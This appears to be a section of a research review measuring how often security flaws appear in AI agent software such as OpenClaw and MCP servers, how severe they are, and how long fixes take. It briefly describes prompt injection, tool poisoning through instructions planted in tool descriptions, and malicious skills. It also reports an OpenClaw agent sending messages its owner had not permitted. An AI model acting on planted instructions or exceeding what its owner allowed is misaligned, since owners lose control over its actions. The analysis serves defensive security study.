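Access control ranks first here, as it does in the advisories. But Reddit influences these percentages more than GitHub does. Its posts averaged two labels each and the GitHub issues barely more than one, so Reddit supplied 329 of the 521 labels. Many posts also describe a worry or a badly configured installation, and the researchers did not check whether an attacker could exploit the problem.

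Users often describe a loss of control with no attacker involved. One owner connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages the owner had not permitted. Another owner's agent kept repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A third complained that OpenClaw kept no record they could use to work out what had gone wrong. These problems are serious for those users, but a list of exploitable flaws would probably include none of them.

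Injection reports in GitHub issues tend to concern missing input checks in the code, while Reddit users write more about prompt injection. Issues can also show developers working on a fix. In one issue, weak approval screens made it hard for users to see what they were agreeing to, so developers added a control that displays pending actions.

The advisories are most misleading about malicious skills. A public issue in early 2026 reported a skill on ClawHub that posed as a finance tool and directed users to malware. According to Li and colleagues, the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12 per cent, and later reports raised the total to 1,184. Yet only 7 of the first 190 advisories concern skills and plugins. An advisory normally describes faulty code in OpenClaw, whereas a malicious skill exploits the trust that OpenClaw gives every skill by design.

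None of these records gives a reliable time to fix for OpenClaw. Akhond and colleagues plot the average resolution time of advisories by severity, but describe the result only as uneven. Of their 180 issues, 137 were closed and 43 were still open when they collected the data. Some of the closed issues may be ones the maintainers decided not to fix. Nobody can calculate a time to fix from the code history for the 130 advisories without a known repair commit.

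### The maintainers' account

Fewer than half of the reports sent to OpenClaw became published advisories. According to the project's own post, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, it received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Reports marked critical were closed as invalid most often, at 95 of 109.

According to the post, many of the rejected reports were about the agent running commands or plugins executing code, which they are designed to do. Others described attacks that required the attacker to already have the owner's access token. The maintainers wrote a security policy that sets out whom OpenClaw trusts, partly so they could cite it when closing such reports.

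The policy assumes that each agent has one trusted user. If the owner shares an agent with other people, they can use its tools too, and the maintainers do not count this as a flaw. They advise companies to give each group its own agent and passwords, and to turn on the sandbox.

This is a reasonable design for a personal assistant, and it would be unfair to count all its consequences as vulnerabilities. But the maintainers are judging reports about their own work, and the figure of 746 depends on their rules. An employee who adds OpenClaw to a busy group chat may not have read the policy. The design is also becoming harder to justify. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), summarising an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 lets several people share a session with one agent. That release also added a sandbox for untrusted code,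 but it is off by default.

The maintainers say that most of their security work concerned threats from multiple users, which most owners never face. That fits the advisories, about half of which are in the gateway and the message channels, the parts that control who can reach the agent. But some vulnerabilities also affect a sole owner, such as CVE-2026-25253, rated 8.8 out of 10, which allowed a website to hijack a connection to the gateway.

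The maintainers also accepted that tighter security would stop some features from working on ordinary single-user machines. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, they recall complaints after they restricted which files the agent could use. Steinberger says it is hard to balance convenience with safe defaults.

The published totals have continued to rise, though more slowly.

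| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 190 | First edition by Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 15 April | 470 | April edition of the same study |
| 30 April | 535 | Published reports, according to OpenClaw |
| 15 May | 602 | Published advisories collected by Zhang, Li and colleagues |
| 23 September | 629 | Advisories reviewed by GitHub, from Segal and colleagues |

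Between mid-April and mid-May the project published four or five advisories a day, down from about seven in the first month. The last row comes from a different list, GitHub's central database, whose staff review advisories before adding them. Some advisories on the project's own page may be missing from it, so the difference between 602 and 629 is not the number of new flaws and does not show that publication nearly stopped over the summer. The maintainers do say that incoming reports have fallen significantly, which they credit to their security work.

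Other lists are much shorter. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories and just over ten CVE numbers by April. Anyone who compared OpenClaw with another agent by CVE numbers alone would miss nearly all of its advisories.

### Can OpenClaw stand for other agents?

OpenClaw is unusually popular and changes unusually fast, and both affect its advisory count. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub. Frequent changes give developers many chances to make mistakes, and fame attracts people who want credit for finding them. The security company AISLE says its researchers and AI system found the flaws behind 15 of the first 73 advisories. A less famous agent could have the same flaws but no advisories because nobody has looked for them.

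AI has also made it easier to look for bugs. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. He told Axios that some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). OpenClaw has added to these reports, since people can set it up to search other projects for bugs and report them.

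Advisories against most other projects won't be distributed across components in the same way either. A quarter of OpenClaw's advisories are in its message channels, and a library such as LangChain has no comparable set of built-in adapters. Developers who use a library also decide what the finished program may do, whereas OpenClaw is a complete program that runs with the privileges of whoever starts it.

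The underlying mistakes are more likely to recur elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues collected dozens of reports on coding agents in which a filter relied on a command's wording to judge it, an approach that also failed in OpenClaw's command rules. Any agent that accepts instructions from several sources also has to track who gave each one, and OpenClaw's developers were surely not the only ones to scatter the checks for this through their code.

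Zhang, Li and colleagues expect many of their scanning rules to work on other agents of the same type, such as Nanobot, which also runs on the user's machine, but they have not tested this. Running the rules on those agents would be a fairly easy way to find out which problems are specific to OpenClaw, provided that someone checked the warnings by hand.

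## How common and how severe are the vulnerabilities, and why do the counts differ?

Automated scanners have flagged between 7 and 97 per cent of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers as vulnerable or risky, depending on the study. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted, which tools they used and whether anyone checked the results, since the servers themselves are unlikely to differ that much between studies.

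Nearly all the prevalence figures are for MCP servers, because there are tens of thousands of them. Agent frameworks are few enough to examine one at a time. Check Point reported flaws in six of the best-known frameworks, so knowing what share is vulnerable wouldn't help a user much.

### What each measure needs as its denominator

Some studies count disclosed vulnerabilities, meaning those with a public record such as a CVE or an advisory. Nobody knows how many projects have been examined closely enough to find a flaw, so researchers can't turn this count into a reliable rate. The total number of projects is a poor substitute for that number because most have probably never had a security review.

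Other studies report the share of projects that a scanner flags. The denominator is then the number of projects the scanner actually processed, which can be much smaller than the number the researchers collected. The result also needs correcting for the scanner's mistakes:

share vulnerable = share flagged × precision / recall

Precision is the proportion of flagged projects that are vulnerable, and recall is the proportion of vulnerable projects that the scanner flags. If a scanner flags 40 per cent of projects with a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent, then 25 per cent of projects are vulnerable (0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8). The flagged share is easy to measure. Measuring precision requires checking flagged projects by hand, and recall is harder to measure because it depends on flaws the scanner missed.

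A few researchers test running servers and confirm the flaws they find. Their measure has to be the share of tested servers with at least one confirmed flaw, because one server can have several. This share comes closest to what a user wants to know, provided that the tested servers resemble the ones people use.

### Why did two searches give 35 and 24?

Two teams searched public records up to February 2026 for "MCP" and counted different numbers of disclosed vulnerabilities.

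| | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | US National Vulnerability Database | CVE catalogue |
| Search terms | "MCP" | "MCP" or the protocol's full name |
| Earliest date | None stated | January 2025 |
| Software included | Open-source servers | Servers, clients, SDKs and platforms that use MCP |
| Test of relevance | Two authors judged whether the record concerned such a server | The description had to mention MCP in an AI context and concern a specific component |
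| Incomplete or unconfirmed records | No rule stated | Removed |
| Records kept | 35 of 116 | 24 of 119 |

He and colleagues have fewer records even though they covered a wider range of software. Only 11 of their 24 records concern servers, so the like-for-like comparison is 35 to 11.

Their stricter rules explain part of it. They removed 12 records that mentioned the protocol only in passing or were incomplete or unconfirmed. Even if all 12 concerned servers, restoring them would raise the total only to 23. They must therefore have missed at least 12 of Shi and colleagues' records in their search, dropped them at an earlier stage, or counted them as clients or SDKs.

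The search by He and colleagues probably missed some vulnerabilities. Their list omits CVE-2025-5276, the flaw in the Markdownify server that Shi and colleagues use as their main example. It also omits CVE-2025-6514 and CVE-2025-49596, although He and colleagues cite both as critical elsewhere in their paper and write that their filtering kept every known high-severity case from public advisories.

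The gaps may exist because the search returned only the top part of the results. The published list gives CVE numbers in reverse order as text, so 9654 comes before 69256. It ends at CVE-2025-66414, and all three missing flaws would come after that point. This pattern is consistent with a cut-off search but doesn't prove it.

Shi and colleagues found the other 18 of their 53 vulnerabilities by reading 147 project issues. Anyone who relied only on the vulnerability database would miss about a third of the flaws in their dataset.

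### How many servers do scanners flag?

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to scan MCP servers in bulk. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) focused on popular Python servers. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) wrote their own scanner and collected servers from six registries (public catalogues). *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) had the largest collection of servers and examined whether existing scanners could be trusted.

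| Study | Sample | Tool | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 servers with at least ten stars | SonarQube, a general code checker | 42 servers (7.2%) |
| Hasan and colleagues | 73 servers from a random sample of the 583 | mcp-scan, which examines tool descriptions | 5.5% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars | CodeQL and Joern, plus Cisco's MCP scanner on some servers | 191 servers (86.0%) |
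| Li and Gao | Servers from four of the six registries | MCPInspect, their own scanner | 833 servers |
| Chen and colleagues | A collection of 64,611 different servers | Several existing scanners | 96.89% |

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers but dropped every project with fewer than ten stars before scanning, so their 7.2 per cent refers to the remaining 583. The study is easy to misread because its abstract describes an evaluation of 1,899 servers.

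The 5.5 per cent is for possible tool poisoning, where someone plants instructions to the model in a tool's description. It comes from 4 of 73 servers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent. The sample is too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that tool poisoning is more common than exposed passwords and keys, which SonarQube found in 3.6 per cent of servers.

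Two of the researchers checked 25 of SonarQube's vulnerability findings by hand to see whether an AI system had sorted them into sensible categories. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit the vulnerabilities.

Kumar and colleagues do not report a precision figure either. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draft 54 search rules for Joern and refined the rules until they ran without errors, but a rule that runs can still match code that has no real flaw. They sent project owners reports that included demonstrations of exploits, but they do not say what share of the 15,962 findings anyone confirmed.

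### Can both 7 and 86 per cent be right?

Both studies sampled fairly popular open-source servers, but their tools differ much more than their samples. For example, Kumar and colleagues found CWE-306, the label for a missing login check on an important function, in 129 of 222 servers (58 per cent). Hasan and colleagues put it in a broader category, lack of access control, and found that whole category in only 1.4 per cent of servers.

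The ten months or so between the two collections of servers are unlikely to explain a difference of about fortyfold. More likely, one set of rules flags almost any unprotected function, while the other matches only a few specific patterns. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates only with the program that started it may have no login check because it doesn't need one. A scanner may not be able to detect this, since the source code alone doesn't always show how people will run the server.

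Low figures can be misleading too. While setting up servers for mcp-scan, Hasan and colleagues noticed one that required full disk access to read Apple's Notes app, and another that approved sensitive operations automatically. Mcp-scan reported neither problem. It reads tool descriptions, not code, so it is unlikely to find ordinary programming flaws.

In their larger measurement, Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the scanners' alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners also disagreed with one another. That makes the figure of 96.89 per cent unreliable, but more than half of the servers could still be vulnerable, because a server can have many alerts and only one needs to be correct. If each alert has a 50 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a server with five alerts has a 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent, chance of having at least one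 real flaw. Real alerts are not independent, since a scanner tends to repeat the same mistake, so the chance for that server would lie between 50 and 97 per cent.

### Registry entries as a denominator

Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers, but they looked for code flaws only in servers from the four registries that link to code hosted elsewhere. Their total of 67,057, which often appears near the 833, also includes servers from the other two registries, Smithery and npm, whose code they did not scan. So 833 divided by 67,057, or 1.2 per cent, is a poor measure of how common these flaws are.

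Registry totals also include many invalid entries. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six catalogues and found that about half were invalid, for example because they were placeholders or had no working code. (The paper gives the number of valid projects as both 8,401 and 8,656.) On MCP Market, one of the largest catalogues, only 26 per cent of server entries passed the researchers' checks.

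Many servers also appear more than once. Chen and colleagues collected 113,927 server entries, of which 64,611 were distinct, and they could get about 37,000 servers running well enough to test. A researcher could therefore report very different rates from the same set of flaws, depending on whether they divide by all entries, distinct servers or working servers.

### What did tests of running servers confirm?

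Padilla avoided these problems by looking for servers that were live on the internet in July 2026, finding 640. Tests of 414 of them led to 68 reported vulnerabilities, all of which passed a manual check. That is about 16 vulnerabilities per 100 tested servers, but some servers may have several, so at most about 16 per cent of the tested servers had a confirmed vulnerability.

Excluding authentication, Padilla lists nine types of finding from the automated part of the test. The numbers of servers flagged for each type add up to 275, about four times the number of confirmed flaws. The total isn't a count of vulnerable servers, because one server can appear under several types. Padilla reviewed by hand only the findings that the software had rated as fairly certain, so some of the others may be real.

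The study's most quoted figure is that 91.8 per cent of tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access to an account. A server without OAuth can still require a password or key, so this figure is not the share of servers open to anyone. In the measurement on 21 July, 106 of 464 live servers, or 23 per cent, offered tools without requiring any credentials.

The selection of servers also raises the figure. Padilla excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, along with others that rejected the test, and these are likely to be better protected. An open server also isn't always a mistake, since one that searches public documentation may have nothing to protect.

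The counts also depend on the date of the test. Of the 464 servers that were live on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Servers that Padilla's software rated as critical, mostly because they seemed to allow unprotected command execution, disappeared less often than the rest, so their share of live servers rose from 8.8 to 11.8 per cent even though their number fell from 41 to 35.

Padilla's sample covers a small part of the roughly 21,000 internet-facing endpoints the search company Censys had identified by May 2026. It also leaves out servers that run only on a user's machine, which may be the majority. One person did all the manual checking, which Padilla acknowledges as a limitation. The upper limit of 16 per cent is probably the best available figure for open, internet-facing servers, but it would be a mistake to apply it to MCP servers in general.

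### How severe are the published flaws?

In all three broad collections of records, most published vulnerabilities are rated high or critical. OpenClaw's advisories, which Zhang, Li and colleagues collected, are a striking exception.

| Records | High or critical |
|---|---|
| MCP vulnerabilities (He and colleagues) | 87.5% |
| Popular agent projects (Shen and colleagues) | 74.1% |
| Advisories for software related to language models (Shifat and colleagues) | about 65% |
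| OpenClaw advisories (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | 33% |

The figure for MCP comes from only 24 records: 14 critical, 7 high, 2 medium and 1 low. If we treat them as a random sample, the true share rated high or critical could be from about 69 to 96 per cent, a range that includes Shen and colleagues' result. CVE-2025-68145, the flaw in mcp-server-git, counts as critical here, but GitHub rated it medium. Using GitHub's rating for that record would lower the share to 83 per cent.

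He and colleagues suggest that MCP flaws are severe because servers often have privileged access to files, databases and other services. This surely contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenClaw can have full access to its owner's machine and only a third of its advisories are high or critical.

Selection probably explains more. Suppose 20 of every 100 flaws are severe, and 60 per cent of severe flaws get a public record but only 10 per cent of the others do. Then 12 severe flaws and 8 others will have public records, so 60 per cent of published flaws will be severe, compared with 20 per cent of all flaws.

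This kind of filtering is likely. Researchers earn more credit, and sometimes money, for reporting a serious flaw. A maintainer who learns of a minor one may fix it without writing an advisory, and the reporter may not request a CVE. OpenClaw's maintainers have published hundreds of advisories for medium- and low-severity flaws, but few of the project's flaws had CVE numbers by April. A study of OpenClaw based on CVEs alone might well have found a much higher share of severe flaws.

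The maintainers may also rate flaws in their own software leniently, which would lower OpenClaw's figure. Reporters have an incentive to overstate severity, and the project rejected most of the reports they marked as critical, so neither side's ratings are a neutral measure of harm.

### Why do popular projects have so many records?

The researchers' methods favour popular software. Hasan and colleagues required ten stars, Kumar and colleagues more than 100, and Shen and colleagues at least 1,000. These thresholds sensibly exclude abandoned experiments, but they make the results weak evidence about the thousands of small servers that users can also install.

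Independent researchers also favour famous projects, as they did with OpenClaw. *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 MCP servers by the security company TrendAI, found that neither popularity nor activity reliably indicated how secure a server was. This suggests that popular projects' long lists of advisories don't simply reflect worse code. Servers with a verification badge had nearly as many security issues on average as those without one.

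Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that some kinds of endorsement are associated with fewer detected vulnerabilities. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that Anthropic's documentation listed as official integrations. If these servers had the same rate as the other 522, the chance of finding none in 61 would be less than 1 per cent. Official status is different from a directory badge, though, and a clean result from one scanner doesn't show that a server is safe. The official mcp-server-git later turned out to have several serious flaws.

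Flaws in small projects are also harder to report. Padilla notes that most developers of the affected servers were individuals, and that many had no security contact or published reporting procedure. Kumar and colleagues encountered the same problem. When nobody replies to a private report, the flaw may never get an advisory, and the project will then appear to have fewer flaws than one whose maintainers respond and publish advisories.

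### Are there more flaws, or more people looking?

The number of advisories for AI software can rise because developers write more code, each project contains more flaws, more people look for flaws, or maintainers publish more of the reports they receive. AI packages' share of the advisories for PyPI, the main Python package registry, could also double within a few months because people searched those packages twice as much, even if the quality of the code didn't change.

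The amount of code has certainly grown. Hasan and colleagues found 1,715 repositories using the official MCP SDKs by March 2025, while Chen and colleagues had more than 64,000 different servers by July 2026. The two teams searched in different ways, so the ratio of these numbers isn't a growth rate. Padilla's list of possible servers grew by 18 per cent in six days, but Padilla thinks this was mostly because the search sources were still adding entries, not because people had deployed that many new servers.

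Counts also depend on how much effort goes into searching. Padilla's 68 advisories came from about ten weeks of work by one person, yet they are nearly three times as many as the records He and colleagues kept from fourteen months of disclosures. At the time of writing, 49 of the 68 were still confidential, with a batch due for release in October 2026. A chart of advisories by publication date would show a jump that month even if developers had introduced all the flaws a year earlier.

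Late identifiers can also make old flaws look like an increase in new ones. The path flaw in mcp-server-git, for example, received a late identifier in July 2026. A fair comparison would merge duplicate identifiers and date each flaw by its first public record.

AI tools have made it much easier to search for vulnerabilities, but they also produce many false positives. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, which covers 19,000 MCP servers, an AI agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000. An agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of these and accepted only 438, or 19 per cent. At that rate, about 2,900 of the 15,000 would remain as possible flaws for people to check.

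Those 2,900 would still far outnumber the MCP vulnerabilities in any dataset built from public records. If a modest fraction proved real and reached maintainers, the number of advisories would multiply even if the quality of new code had not declined. The same company could have reported a figure six times as high if it had stopped after the first agent.

Researchers could separate the causes better by running one unchanged scanner on old and new releases of a fixed set of packages. If confirmed flaws per package stayed level while advisories for those packages rose, the likely reason would be that people were searching for flaws more or publishing more of them. If confirmed flaws rose as well, the code would be getting worse, or at least each package would contain more of it.

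## How long do fixes take, and what stays unfixed?

Maintainers of agent software fix many reported vulnerabilities within two weeks. But in the three datasets that record the outcome, 20 to 28 per cent of entries had no fix when the researchers checked. Some maintainers never answered the report, and others replied that the software was working as intended.

| Records | Fixed | Not fixed | Mean time to fix |
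|---|---|---|---|
| Popular agent projects (Shen and colleagues) | 159 | 62 (28%) | 30.3 days |
| MCP servers (Shi and colleagues) | 41 | 12 (23%) | 37.3 days |
| Advisories for software related to language models (Shifat and colleagues) | 237 | 59 (20%) | Not reported |

The three teams define a fix differently. Shen and colleagues count any mitigation, including a written warning to users (25 cases) and moving risky code into a package marked experimental (12 cases). Some of the mitigations in the first two rows failed to stop the attack.

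Shifat and colleagues report each advisory's fix status at the time of collection. Their totals add up to 296 for 295 advisories, possibly because one advisory covers packages in two registries. The unfixed share was about 19 per cent for both Python and npm packages but 45 per cent for Go, which had only 22 entries. The overall share is lower than in Shen and colleagues' study, likely in part because maintainers often wait for a fix before publishing an advisory. Shen and colleagues also included public issues, which anyone can open and a maintainer can ignore.

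### How fast are the fixes that do arrive?

For the 159 mitigated vulnerabilities in Shen and colleagues' study, the median time to mitigation was 11 days. A quarter took two days or less, a quarter took 50 days or more, and the slowest took 209. The slow cases pull the mean up to 30.3 days. The researchers don't state exactly when they start counting, but their categories suggest that it is when developers receive the report.

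They call a mitigation "high-priority" if it came within 60 days, a limit they chose from their own experience. Developers met that limit for 133 of the 221 vulnerabilities (60 per cent). Shi and colleagues use the same categories for MCP servers and find almost the same share, 33 of 53 (62 per cent).

Shi and colleagues measure fix time from the earliest public report to the commit that contains the fix. This leaves out any time maintainers spent on a private report, so it can make them look faster than they were. Users may also have to wait for a release after the commit.

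Fixes to MCP servers changed an average of 204 lines of code, 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. A few very large changes could account for much of these averages, and developers sometimes include unrelated work in the same commit. Still, the figures suggest that many fixes required more than adding a single check.

Ordinary issues show a similar pattern, with many resolved quickly and a few slowly. In *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), the median time to resolve an issue ranged from about one day for LlamaIndex to more than ten for Semantic Kernel and Haystack, and the mean was higher than the median for every framework. These figures don't measure how long security fixes take, because they cover all kinds of issues and a maintainer can close an issue without changing any code.

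### Why are averages over fixed cases too low?

The average time to fix leaves out vulnerabilities that are still open. Suppose ten vulnerabilities are reported on the same day. If maintainers fix five of them after 10 days and the other five are still open after 100, the average time to fix is 10 days.

Shen and colleagues' median of 11 days covers only the 159 mitigated vulnerabilities. We can estimate the median for all 221 if we assume that the 62 open ones will all stay open longer than the mitigated ones did. The median is then the 111th shortest duration, which is at about the 70th percentile of the mitigated cases (111 / 159 = 0.698). The 75th percentile of those cases is 50 days, so the median for all 221 lies between 11 and 50 days.

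The assumption is a little pessimistic, because a bug reported a week before the researchers collected their data might still be fixed quickly. They don't give the ages of the open cases, but if many were recent, the true median would be closer to 11 days.

Including the open cases changes the slower end of the distribution more. Three-quarters of the mitigated vulnerabilities were resolved within 50 days, but the equivalent figure for all 221 cannot be calculated yet because only 72 per cent had any mitigation. Assuming all 62 open cases lasted longer than 60 days, as 26 of the mitigated ones did, 88 vulnerabilities (40 per cent) exceeded that limit.

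For MCP servers, Shi and colleagues report that the unpatched flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. That is a waiting time so far, so it will grow until someone fixes them. Combining it with the mean for fixed flaws gives a minimum for the average over all 53:

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 53 ≈ 50 days

A common way to estimate the eventual average is to divide the total waiting time by the number of fixes, which gives about 64 days. This assumes an open flaw is equally likely to be fixed on any day, however old it is. The estimate is probably still too low, because some maintainers have decided not to fix the flaw.

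### Why do some reports stay open?

Shen and colleagues label 52 of their 62 open cases "no response", but the label covers developers who disputed that a report described a vulnerability as well as those who ignored it. In the other 10, developers acknowledged a risk but did nothing about it. For MCP servers, by contrast, maintainers left 9 flaws unfixed after responding, and only 3 reports got no response.

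Most of the 10 acknowledged cases in agent projects involve unchecked model output. The developers' comments explain why they were reluctant to act.

CVE-2024-42835 concerns a component that runs Python code in Langflow, a tool for building agents. A Langflow developer saw little point in changing it. The developer wrote that even a sandbox would not be enough, because "there are too many ways to escape it". Whoever runs Langflow should know about the risk and not let clients execute code.

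LlamaIndex's maintainers took a similar view of CVE-2024-23751, the flaw in the feature that turns questions into database commands. "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL," one wrote. They expect developers who build on LlamaIndex to understand the risks. Under the project's security policy, SQL vulnerabilities generally don't qualify for a reward or a CVE number.

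MetaGPT's developers were more sympathetic to the report they received, CVE-2024-23750, but worried about losing a necessary function. MetaGPT writes software and runs it to test it. If a user asks for a program that cleans up old files, MetaGPT has to let the program delete files to test it. A rule against deletion would make MetaGPT safer but would also prevent this testing.

Unclear reporting rules may add to the problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined how AI vendors handle vulnerability reports and found that most of them (115) had not updated their policies to cover AI vulnerabilities. A vendor may still fix a flaw that its policy doesn't mention, as Cursor did when it patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. But a researcher who finds a similar flaw can't tell in advance whether the vendor will accept the report.

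### Is a powerful tool a feature or a flaw?

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. Most of the reports concerned malicious MCP servers, which can put instructions to the model in a tool's description or change a tool after the user has accepted it.

| Software | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|
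| LangChain, first report | The library should pass on a server's information exactly as it is |
| LangChain, second report | Skipping a check on the format of tool arguments is intended behaviour |
| AutoGen | The attacker must control the server, and the documentation treats servers as trusted |
| Official MCP SDK | The host should review tool calls |
| Haystack | Users should vet a server as they would any other outside service |

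Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an "accountability vacuum", in which each organisation leaves the problem to another. The SDK's maintainers leave it to the host. LangChain passes text along without checking it, so in practice the model has to detect the attack. In the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded between 0.4 and 49.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

There are good arguments for the maintainers' position. People who install a malicious program don't usually blame the operating system for running it, and a malicious MCP server is similar. The administrator, unlike the framework's developers, knows whether a code tool will serve three trusted colleagues or the whole internet. Treating every powerful feature as a vulnerability would also make the real mistakes harder to find among reports of intended behavior. OpenClaw's maintainers complained that many of the reports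 they rejected treated intended behavior as a vulnerability.

The objection is that the people expected to take precautions often can't or don't. Shen and colleagues doubt that users know enough about security to configure these tools safely, and point out that many will choose convenience. Langflow's advice to keep clients from running code helps against a malicious user, but less against instructions planted in a web page that a trusted user's agent reads. Vetting an MCP server also offers limited protection, since a server that is harmless when checked can change later.

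The SDK maintainers respond that the host should review each tool call. This would be a good safeguard if hosts did it, but most of the host applications that Majeed and colleagues studied run tools without asking anyone. The maintainers may be right that the check belongs in the host, but that doesn't help the users of those applications.

Five rejections is a small sample, reported by researchers who think that frameworks should do more. A project can also make improvements without calling something a vulnerability. Deepset, the company behind Haystack, promised to make the risks clearer in its documentation.

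Shen and colleagues suggest replacing broad tools with narrower ones. An agent for data analysis could have separate tools for fetching, processing and charting data, each with its own permissions, instead of one tool that runs any code. They are less optimistic about isolating agents in containers, because a service with millions of users can't easily create a container for every session, and isolation helps little when the agent's job is to change a real database. They want governments and industry groups to define what counts as secure for each common use of agents.

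Until someone does, defaults seem the best place to settle the dispute. If a code tool stays restricted until an administrator lifts the restriction, MetaGPT can still test a file-cleaning program, but the administrator has to make a decision about the risk first. A warning in the documentation gives much weaker assurance, because people can use the tool without reading the warning.

### When do users hear about a fix?

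*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) treats a vulnerability's introduction, report, fix and advisory as separate events. The times above run roughly from the report to the fix. The date of the advisory may depend mostly on a disclosure timetable. Padilla, for example, put most of the advisories on MCP servers under a 90-day embargo, so their publication dates will be a better guide to when the embargo ended than to when anyone fixed the servers.

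GitHub adds another step by reviewing some advisories, which involves checking the report and matching it to the affected packages. Reviewed advisories can then trigger Dependabot, which warns developers when their project depends on a vulnerable package. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of 288,604 advisories (8 per cent) by August 2025. Many of the rest don't affect packages in the registries that GitHub supports.

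Advisories reach GitHub's review by two main routes. Either the project's maintainers publish an advisory on GitHub, or the flaw first appears in the US National Vulnerability Database. For advisories published after June 2022, the median time from the fixed release to GitHub's review was 2 days when maintainers published the advisory and 28 days when the flaw first appeared in the database. A quarter of the database cases took more than 127 days. Before the review, attackers can study the public fix to work out the flaw, while many developers have had no alert telling them to install it.

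The researchers describe the average time from fix to review with a simple queueing model:

T = 1 / (μ₁ − λ) + p / μ₂

Here λ is the number of advisories arriving per day, μ₁ is the number GitHub can review per day, p is the share that go through the national database first, and 1/μ₂ is the average extra delay on that route. With their estimates (λ = 3.413, μ₁ = 3.433, p = 0.474 and μ₂ = 0.006), the average is about 129 days. It is far above the medians because some advisories wait for years. If only 10 per cent took the slower route, the average would fall to about 67 days.

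The first term is more worrying. It is 50 days in this example because GitHub can review only slightly more advisories than arrive. If λ rose by 0.01, to 3.423, the term would double to 100 days. The researchers chose μ₁ and μ₂ to match the delays they observed, so the exact numbers are not a forecast. But any queue this close to capacity will grow quickly when more work arrives.

The workload did grow in 2026. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published that year by 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. For most advisories on the faster route, the median delay between the maintainers' publication and GitHub's review rose from 0.4 days in January to 5.7 in May, 29.3 in July and 41.4 in September. These figures leave out advisories that GitHub had not yet reviewed, so they have the same problem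 as an average that covers only fixed vulnerabilities.

If a study used GitHub's review date as the repair date, fixes would therefore appear to have become about a hundred times slower within nine months, even if maintainers were working as fast as before.

### Does help from coding agents make a difference?

Developers increasingly use AI coding agents to write security fixes. Segal and colleagues looked for traces of these agents in the commits that security advisories cite. They found traces in commits cited by 469 advisories, across 189 repositories of open-source software of all kinds. In 448 cases, the commit credited an agent directly, most often Claude. In the other 21, the commit added instructions or settings for an agent. The researchers discarded another 29 because they had mistaken a human contributor named Devin for the agent of that name.

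Of the 469 advisories, 431 date from 2026. From July to September, they made up 6 to 10 per cent of each month's reviewed advisories. The true share of fixes involving AI may be higher, because developers don't always credit the tool, and the credit can disappear when they merge a change.

GitHub took an average of 21.95 days to review these advisories, compared with 19.45 days for others published in the same months. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1.7 days faster to 7.2 days slower, so there is no clear difference.

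Because the queue was growing so quickly, the researchers also compared advisories from the same week. On the faster route, advisories with signs of an agent had a median delay of 7.4 days, compared with 5.3 days for the others. The gap is modest but probably not due to chance. The researchers found no clear difference on the slower route.

The measured time starts when the advisory is published, so these results don't show whether agents help maintainers repair flaws sooner. An agent could have cut the repair from a month to an hour without changing the measured time. A commit that credits an agent also doesn't show how much of the fix the agent wrote.

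There is some evidence on repair times for software in general. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a reported flaw. Among fixed cases, the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 cases. If AI tools have made fixes faster to write, they have not yet shortened the whole process for these vendors. The deadline probably influences the times too, since vendors have little reason to finish long before it.

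### Do users install the fixes?

A released fix protects only the people who install it. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-facing servers running the model software Ollama. For each of five vulnerabilities, the researchers identified addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again on 13 February 2026. Only 0.4 to 2.9 per cent had upgraded, depending on the vulnerability.

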